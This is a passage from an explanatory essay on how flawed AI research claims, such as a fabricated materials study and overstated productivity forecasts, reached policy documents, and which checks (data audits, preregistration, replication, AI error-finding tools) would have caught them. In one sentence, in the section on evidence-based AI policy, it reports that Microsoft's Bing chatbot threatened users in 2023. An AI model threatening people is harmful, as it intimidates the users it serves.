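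*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) shows what can happen when someone changes several inputs at once. In a new experiment, workers with AI were 1.81 times as productive as those without it. The paper assumes that better models will cut the time for a task by another 8% a year, so after five years it will take 66% as long as with AI now:

1.813 / 0.92⁵ = 2.75 times as productive, a gain of 175%

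It then puts this gain into Acemoglu's framework:

19.9% × 175.1% × 57% ≈ 20%

This is 28 times Acemoglu's first result, but the new experiment accounts for only part of the difference. The calculation leaves out the 23%, which in effect assumes that automating every task AI can help with would be profitable. It also treats a 175% productivity gain as a 175% cost saving, which is impossible. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast saves about 64% of the time. With 64%, the formula gives about 7%, and restoring the 23% lowers that to 1.7%. Even that figure is uncertain, because the formula is an approximation that works best for small changes.

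Forecasts can also look more independent than they are. According to Cunningham, an International Monetary Fund forecast for Europe used Acemoglu's framework with the same 19.9%, 23% and 27%. The ECB also published a forecast based on the framework. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) is based on it as well, and used the same 23% but assumed that labour savings would grow from about 25% to 40%. A large error in the 23% would make several forecasts wrong at once, so their agreement is weak evidence for any of them.

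Optimistic forecasters also rely on each other's forecasts. The Bank for International Settlements assumed that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, based partly on an earlier forecast by Goldman Sachs. Economists can also use the same formula and get very different estimates. Aghion and Bunel put inputs from their own reading of the research into Acemoglu's formula and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, almost as much as Acemoglu expected over ten years.

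None of this makes the two original experiments unreliable. They measured how AI affected particular people doing particular work, but the forecasters needed an estimate for other workers and other kinds of work.

### Three kinds of influence on policy

A claim can appear in a policy document without affecting the document's argument or what a government decides to do. There is more evidence that the claims appeared in policy documents than that they changed the arguments, and there is even less evidence that they changed government decisions.

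Citations in policy documents are easy to find, partly because Overton provides a searchable index of those documents. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) notes that such citations measure attention from policymakers "or at least from authors of policy documents". Officials or official bodies cited the materials study, the electricity ratio and the Stanford paper. Most of the documents citing them used the claim as an illustration, and their main conclusions did not depend on it.

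A claim changed an argument if the conclusion no longer follows once the claim is removed. The Congressional Research Service in effect tested this when it removed the materials study from its note, and the note's conclusion about which workers benefit most changed. This is the only clear example among the eight cases of a claim that changed an argument, since Lagarde's speech had other evidence for its argument.

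A better-known example, from economics, is Reinhart and Rogoff's "Growth in a Time of Debt" (2010), which became part of the case for cutting public spending in the US and the UK. Economists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst challenged its main findings in 2013. Social Science Space's *the risks of using research based evidence in policymaking* (2023) counted 320 citations of Reinhart and Rogoff's paper in policy documents from 23 countries. Politicians certainly used it to argue for cuts, but some may have wanted them anyway.

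It is hard to prove that a study changed a government's decision, because that takes evidence that the government would otherwise have acted differently, such as a draft law that changed after the study came out or testimony from people who were in the room. No such evidence has come to light for any of the eight claims. The closest case is the fall in technology shares after the report on failed pilots, but those decisions were made by investors, not governments.

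The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because Overton indexes citations and would have no record of an official who dropped an AI project after reading that 95% of them fail.

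## Which checks would have caught the errors

No single check would have caught all eight errors. A phone call to the company could have stopped the materials study, but it would not have helped with the electricity ratio, which came from a published calculation that anyone could read. The table matches each check with the cases where it would probably have helped. These matches are judgements made in hindsight, which makes errors look easier to find than they were.

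| Check | Where it would probably have helped | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the data's owner | Materials study | A few hours |
| Preregistration with a detailed plan | Education review, 95% report | Days or weeks of planning |
| Reproduction | Education review | About two weeks per paper |
| Independent replication | Programmers' speed, young workers' jobs | Months, and sometimes a whole new trial |
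| Review by a specialist | Materials study, ransomware paper | Hours or days |
| Publishing the full report with its denominators | 95% report | Almost nothing |
| Private test questions | Coding benchmark | New questions, and less outside scrutiny |
| Reading the original and checking its date | Ransomware paper, electricity ratio, programmers' speed | Under an hour |

### Asking whether the data exist

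The simplest way to audit data is to ask its owner. Someone at MIT could have asked the materials company whether it had run the experiment and agreed to share the results. The paper could still have kept the company anonymous, because only the auditor needed its name. But the auditor would have had to find the right person at the company without relying on Toner-Rodgers. He admitted faking an agreement and had apparently registered a web address resembling Corning's, so anyone who asked him for proof might have received a convincing forgery.

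This check would not have helped with the other seven claims, because nobody seriously doubts that their data exist. A more thorough audit compares a sample of the numbers with their sources. It could have caught the education review's errors, since Ingebrigtsen and Lukic found numbers that Wang and Fan had miscopied from the original studies.

Some journals employ a data editor, who checks that authors have supplied their data and code and that the code produces the published results. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, looked at 12 leading journals and found that the share of papers with data and code rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021–2023. At journals that appointed a data editor in those years, much of the improvement came within a year of the appointment. Other things were changing too, so the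 editors may not account for all of the improvement.

Data editors usually see only part of the evidence. Of the 110 papers that Brodeur and colleagues examined closely, only about 30% came with both the raw data and the code that cleaned it. An editor who receives a cleaned file can confirm that the tables follow from it, but not that anyone collected the data. Toner-Rodgers could in principle have invented a file, but that would have been much harder than inventing tables, because four years of records on 1,018 scientists would have had to agree with every result in the paper.

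Companies often can't let researchers post their records. A journal could instead send an analyst to work with the data under the same confidentiality agreement as the authors. With ADP's payroll records, such an analyst might have noticed sooner how much the within-firm estimate depended on matching job titles to occupations. Some companies might refuse, though, and a journal that insisted would lose studies that nobody could do without those companies' records.

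Most research gets far less scrutiny than this. SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, looked for the data behind 600 social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018. It found data for only 24% of them, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

### Preregistration

Preregistration deals with a different problem, which researchers call p-hacking: trying one analysis after another until something is statistically significant. Suppose an AI tool has no effect at all, and a team measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one does is:

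1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A team that publicly names its main outcome in advance can't quietly switch to one that happened to give a better result, but many registrations aren't detailed enough to prevent this. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) studied 15,992 test results from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. They found no meaningful difference between the results of preregistered trials and other trials, but trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. Researchers who write full plans may be more careful in other ways, so the plans themselves may not account for the whole difference.

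Some journals go further and review the plan before the study begins, then commit to publishing the paper whatever the results. There is clearer evidence that this reduces p-hacking and publication bias than there is for preregistration alone. But researchers have to wait for reviewers before they start, and by then the AI model they planned to test may have been replaced.

A preregistered plan might have helped the 95% report, which gave two definitions of success, and the education review, which included studies that didn't fit its own question. It wouldn't have stopped anyone from inventing data, since a fabricator can register a plan too. It also helps less when researchers analyse old records, as the Stanford economists did, because they may have seen the data before writing the plan. They could still preregister their next update by naming its headline comparison before ADP's new figures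 arrive. That would take little work, and readers wouldn't have to wonder why the comparison had changed.

### Rerunning the analysis

Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues ran their project through the Institute for Replication, which recruits researchers to recheck published papers. Many join at one-day "replication games", where small teams each pick a paper in their field. The 110 papers came from 2022 and 2023. The teams could reproduce the published results 85% of the time using the original data and code.

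They then made other reasonable choices, such as leaving out extreme values or adding control variables. After these changes, 72% of the estimates that had been statistically significant remained so in the same direction. Only three papers lost all their significant results. More experienced teams found less robust results, so the true figure may be lower than 72%. The journals all had strict rules on sharing data, so the 85% is close to a best case.

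The most useful part of the exercise was reading the code. The project found errors in about a quarter of papers, and some were serious, such as data sets with large numbers of duplicated entries and a main treatment variable with the wrong labels. A program with an error like that will produce the same wrong table every time, so rerunning it does little to reveal the error. Reading the code takes longer. The teams spent an average of 13 active days on each paper, and some spent far more.

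Among older papers, SCORE's researchers could at least approximately reproduce 91% of those that came with data and code, but only 38% of those whose data set they had to rebuild from public sources. Saunders points out in *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)* that many of the strongest transparency rules came in after 2018, when SCORE's sample ends. That may explain why the Institute for Replication got better results, although the two projects also covered different journals.

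Two weeks spent reproducing the education review's results before publication could have saved its journal a year of trouble. But reproduction would not have caught the ransomware paper's error, which was in the labels. The paper's 80.8% follows exactly from its tables, so a program that repeated the sum would have confirmed the figure.

AI could make the mechanical part of checking a paper's results much less work. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) describe a workflow that collects a paper's files, sets up the right software, runs the code and compares the output with the published regression tables. They applied it to a sample of 384 political science studies. A match doesn't show that the code does what the paper describes, so someone would still need to read at least the important parts of the code.

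### Testing the claim again

Independent replication can show whether a finding holds beyond the original data, but it is usually the slowest and most expensive check. METR's second experiment on programmers took seven months to appear and still gave unreliable results. Replication was much cheaper for the finding about young workers because Tucker and others could test it with existing government data, without recruiting anyone.

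A failed replication can also be hard to interpret. In SCORE's largest replication study, Tyner and colleagues' *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), about half of the papers replicated by the usual standard of a significant result in the same direction. The replicators also tried 12 other standards, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Repeating a study faithfully is hard too. In their example, a 2009 experiment asked Americans about President Obama, and a new version could ask about Obama again or about the current president. The right choice depends on what the experiment was about. Replications of AI studies face a similar choice between the original model and a current one.

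*Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* argues that nobody can call a replication rate low without first setting a target. This is fair, since a field in which everything replicated might only be testing what everyone already knew. Effect sizes are more useful to a forecaster. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the replicators picked only positive results, but forecasters tend to pick those too. Anyone who has to rely on a single striking study should probably assume that the real effect is smaller, although SCORE's sample can't show how much smaller for AI.

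### Specialists and predictions

The materials paper went first to labour economists, who could judge its statistics well but not its chemistry. Shindel, writing in The BS Detector, thought it would have passed peer review at an economics journal if it had not become so famous. Shindel also objected that the paper measured a material's quality by how close its properties, such as refractive index, came to target values. In a real lab, a new material's worth often depends more on whether it is durable, cheap and easy to make. Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist, was sceptical from the start because novelty is hard to define for materials.

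A journal or seminar organiser can get this kind of advice by inviting one reviewer from the field under study. Shindel suggested allowing comments on arXiv preprints, so that a materials scientist's doubts could reach the economists discussing the paper. Someone would have to moderate the comments, but that seems worth the effort. For the ransomware paper, a conversation with one person who investigates attacks would probably have been enough to catch the errors. Specialists can be wrong or have their own interests, so their doubts are a reason to ask for evidence, not proof that a paper is wrong.

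Before publishing a result, researchers can also ask experts to predict it. The predictions make it harder to claim later that a surprising result was obvious, and readers can see when a result is far from what experts expected. But predictions can't show whether the experts or the study is right. The experts METR surveyed predicted that AI would make programmers much faster, and its trial found that AI made them slower. The trial was sound, and an editor who rejected surprising results would have rejected it.

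Predictions are more useful for deciding what to check first. In SCORE, about half of the findings replicated, and two methods of collecting people's forecasts predicted the outcome correctly 76% and 78% of the time. None of the three automated systems used for the same task was consistently effective. A funder with enough money for ten replications could ask a panel which of a hundred AI studies seem least likely to replicate, and start with those.

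### Interests, denominators and private tests

Disclosing interests takes a sentence or two. It might have made reporters look harder at the ransomware paper and the 95% report, though it would not have revealed the mistake in either. It also protects honest researchers, because a reader who discovers an undisclosed tie will tend to assume it biased the work.

Publishing the denominator would have been a more effective check on the 95% report. If its summary had said that about a fifth of organisations had piloted a task-specific tool and a quarter of those had succeeded, nobody would have had grounds to write that 95% of pilots were failing. The full report should also have been available without filling in a form, although the ransomware paper shows that people may not look at public tables either.

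Keeping test questions private makes it harder for answers to leak into training data, but it also hides bad questions. OpenAI's engineers could examine SWE-bench Verified because they had the tests, and outsiders could check their examples, which would be impossible with a fully private benchmark. A reasonable compromise is to publish a sample of the questions and let independent auditors see the rest. The unpublished questions still become less secure with each use, because a company could in principle keep a copy whenever someone tests its model on its servers.

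### AI tools that look for errors

Since 2025 researchers have built AI tools to find mistakes in papers. Academica's *How AI tools are being used to identify errors in research papers* reports that a mistake in a widely publicised 2024 paper prompted two of them, the Black Spatula Project and YesNoError. According to heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, checking one paper cost the Black Spatula Project between 15 cents and several dollars, and about 10% of the errors it flagged were false alarms. An expert still had to confirm each error, which costs far more than running the tool.

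People can easily misread a false-alarm rate. It may be the share of a tool's warnings that are wrong, or the share of sound papers that the tool wrongly flags. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 papers contain a serious error, and a tool catches half of them. If it also flags 10% of the 950 sound papers, most of its warnings will be wrong:

95 false alarms / (95 + 25) = 79%

The published trials mostly report the first kind of rate, so 10% means one bad warning in ten.

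| Trial | What the tool checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, 2025 | 83 papers with 91 known serious errors | Best model found about a fifth |
| *To Err Is Human*, 2025 | 2,500 published AI papers | 17% of 316 checked warnings were wrong |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026 | 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers without planted errors | Most systems had under 10% of warnings clearly wrong |

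*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (May 2025) is the oldest of these tests and the most realistic, because it used errors serious enough to lead to a correction or a retraction. Across eight runs, the same model rarely found the same errors again, according to the paper's abstract. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts checked 316 mistakes that a tool had flagged and confirmed about 263 of them. This shows how often the tool's warnings were right, but not how many mistakes it missed.

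*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), published in November, tested much newer models. On the 15 machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections, of which a panel judged 12 clearly false. More structured instructions cut this to 69 objections, 9 of them false. The false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 13% because the tool made fewer general criticisms, which are rarely wrong. A tool can therefore have a low false-alarm rate because many of its criticisms are general. Even at the 9% rate, an editor would have had to read almost nine objections per paper, most of which might not have affected the paper's conclusions.

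Other researchers plant errors in papers and test whether a model finds them. This makes scoring easy, but planted errors can be too simple. *FLAWS* (2025) used AI models to insert the errors, then discarded any that a model could readily identify. Only 39% of the errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted and 7% of those that GPT-5 inserted remained.

The planted errors in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) include an abstract that reports a 2.5-fold speed-up when the results give 2.25, and a p-value of 0.08 described as "significant". Several of the eight sources contained similar mistakes. The materials paper marked estimates as significant that were too small relative to their standard errors, the education review's headline number apparently didn't match its chart, and the ransomware paper swapped two groups' attack counts. A tool that caught such mistakes would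 have given readers an early reason to look closer. It could not have shown that the materials data were unreliable, and it would not catch a paper whose invented numbers were consistent.

### Why mathematics is different

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on the same construction. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) that OpenAI attached an explanation to each withdrawn paper and revised 14 others.

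The correction lag was less than a day, compared with 351 days for the education review. A proof can be corrected this quickly because everything a reader needs to check it is on the page. If the author writes it in a formal language, software such as Lean can check every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they meant to solve.

Software can't check in this way whether a company gave an AI tool to 1,018 scientists. Only the arithmetic in an empirical paper resembles a proof, and it was rarely the main problem in the eight cases. But any research institute could copy the way OpenAI handled the withdrawals, with a public log that lists each change and the reason for it. MIT Sloan posted a note that its ransomware paper was "being updated" but didn't list the changes or give a reason for them.

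Fast corrections did not satisfy everyone. A group of professional mathematicians that campaigns to protect mathematics from AI objected that nobody had asked for the work, and called the mass release a display of power. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company welcomed scrutiny and would withdraw whatever it could not fix. In August the company had also accepted responsibility for the correctness of its earlier results, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). The complaints in that story were about academic norms, which proof checkers cannot enforce.

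### What a reader can check in an hour

A journalist, forecaster or legislative analyst can't audit a company's data, but can do the following before repeating a number.

1. Find the original study and the sentence that contains the number. This would have restored the "at most" to the electricity estimate.
2. Write the number as a fraction, and work out what the top and bottom count. Adding up the ransomware paper's tables takes about five minutes.
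3. Note which AI model the researchers tested, on whom, and when. METR's 19% came from 16 experienced programmers with tools from early 2025.
4. Search for a newer version, a retraction or a follow-up by the same researchers.
5. Find out who paid for the work and what they sell.
6. Email someone who knows the subject and had no part in the study.

An hour of these checks would have exposed the main problem with most of the eight claims, though not with the materials study or the finding about young workers. An analyst who wanted to cite the materials study in early 2025 could at least have written that it was an unreviewed preprint by one student, with data from a company nobody could identify. A forecaster can also rerun a forecast without a study's number. If the conclusion changes, readers should know that it depends on that one study.

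Chatbots can speed up some of these steps, but they often miss retractions, so checking the journal's own page for a notice is safer.

A paper may be retracted long after a document cites it, so checking once is not enough. In August 2026 Retraction Watch reported that the publisher BMJ Group had retracted a paper on COVID-19 vaccines and mortality that had featured in a US Senate hearing. An office that publishes many reports could store the permanent identifier of every paper it cites and automatically compare them each night with the Retraction Watch Database, which is free to download. If there was a match, the report's author would decide whether the conclusion still held and add a dated note.

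This check would take little effort, but of the eight claims, it would have flagged only the education review. For preprints and institutes' reports, someone would have to revisit the original page every few months. An office with little time could limit this to the sources its conclusions depend on.

### The dispute over waiting for evidence

Governments may have to act before these checks are finished. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI can delay the rules that would produce that evidence.

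They argue that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study whatever is easiest to measure, and many of them have worked for technology companies or received funding from them. A new kind of disaster may leave no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

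Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent decades calling for more research while the harm continued. In 1965 a doctor told the US Congress that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". People who now call for evidence on AI may be sincere, but companies that want to avoid regulation can use the same argument.

Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, such as by banning a particular use. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register large models, report accidents or let outsiders assess the risks. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they see it as a reason to adopt process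 rules sooner, because those rules generate information. They list 15 process rules that governments could pass without first agreeing on which risks are real.

They consider two objections to process rules. The first is that the rules would burden developers. They reply that process rules usually cost less than substantive ones and that the largest developers had already promised to do some of the work. The second is that process rules would lead to stricter ones. They reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers. The second reply is stronger. Small companies have made no such promises, and firms can fill in forms for years without anyone learning much from them.

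Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 19 other scholars argued for evidence-based AI policy in the journal *Science* in July 2025. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* introduces their paper. At its strongest, their argument is that a rule based on a mistaken belief costs money and may leave people no safer. They want governments to ask how much risk AI adds to what people can already do, for example with a search engine. If the worry is that AI will help someone make a biological weapon, controls on the companies that sell the ingredients may protect people better than controls on the AI, but a government can't tell without evidence.

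Bommasani and colleagues don't want governments to wait for that evidence. They recommend encouraging tests before a model's release, requiring companies to disclose more about safety, monitoring harm after release, and protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith. They also suggest agreeing in advance on what governments should do if particular evidence emerges, which is rather like preregistration. People who disagree about whether a danger will arrive in two years or twenty can still agree on how to respond when it does, and agreeing early makes it harder for either side to change its criteria later.

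The two papers agree on a great deal. Both mention the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' misuse of uncertainty, and both recommend more disclosure, outside testing and reporting of incidents. Much of the first paper's criticism was aimed at an earlier article, from 2024, in which Bommasani and 16 others argued that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues called the article's proposed milestones too vague to be useful and complained that five of its authors, including a vice-president at Meta, had company ties it did not disclose. The 2025 paper does list its authors' ties to companies.

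Researchers still disagree about how to treat expensive, restrictive rules against dangers that nobody has yet observed. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the strength of the evidence should guide where governments intervene. Casper and colleagues fear that, for some dangers, strong enough evidence will never arrive in time. Neither group specifies how much evidence would justify such a rule, and the answer surely depends on how bad the danger is and how easily the government could reverse the rule. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, help scientists agree on questions like these.

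Better disclosure would have helped with some of the eight claims, such as the electricity ratio and the finding about young workers, but governments would still have to check what companies reported.
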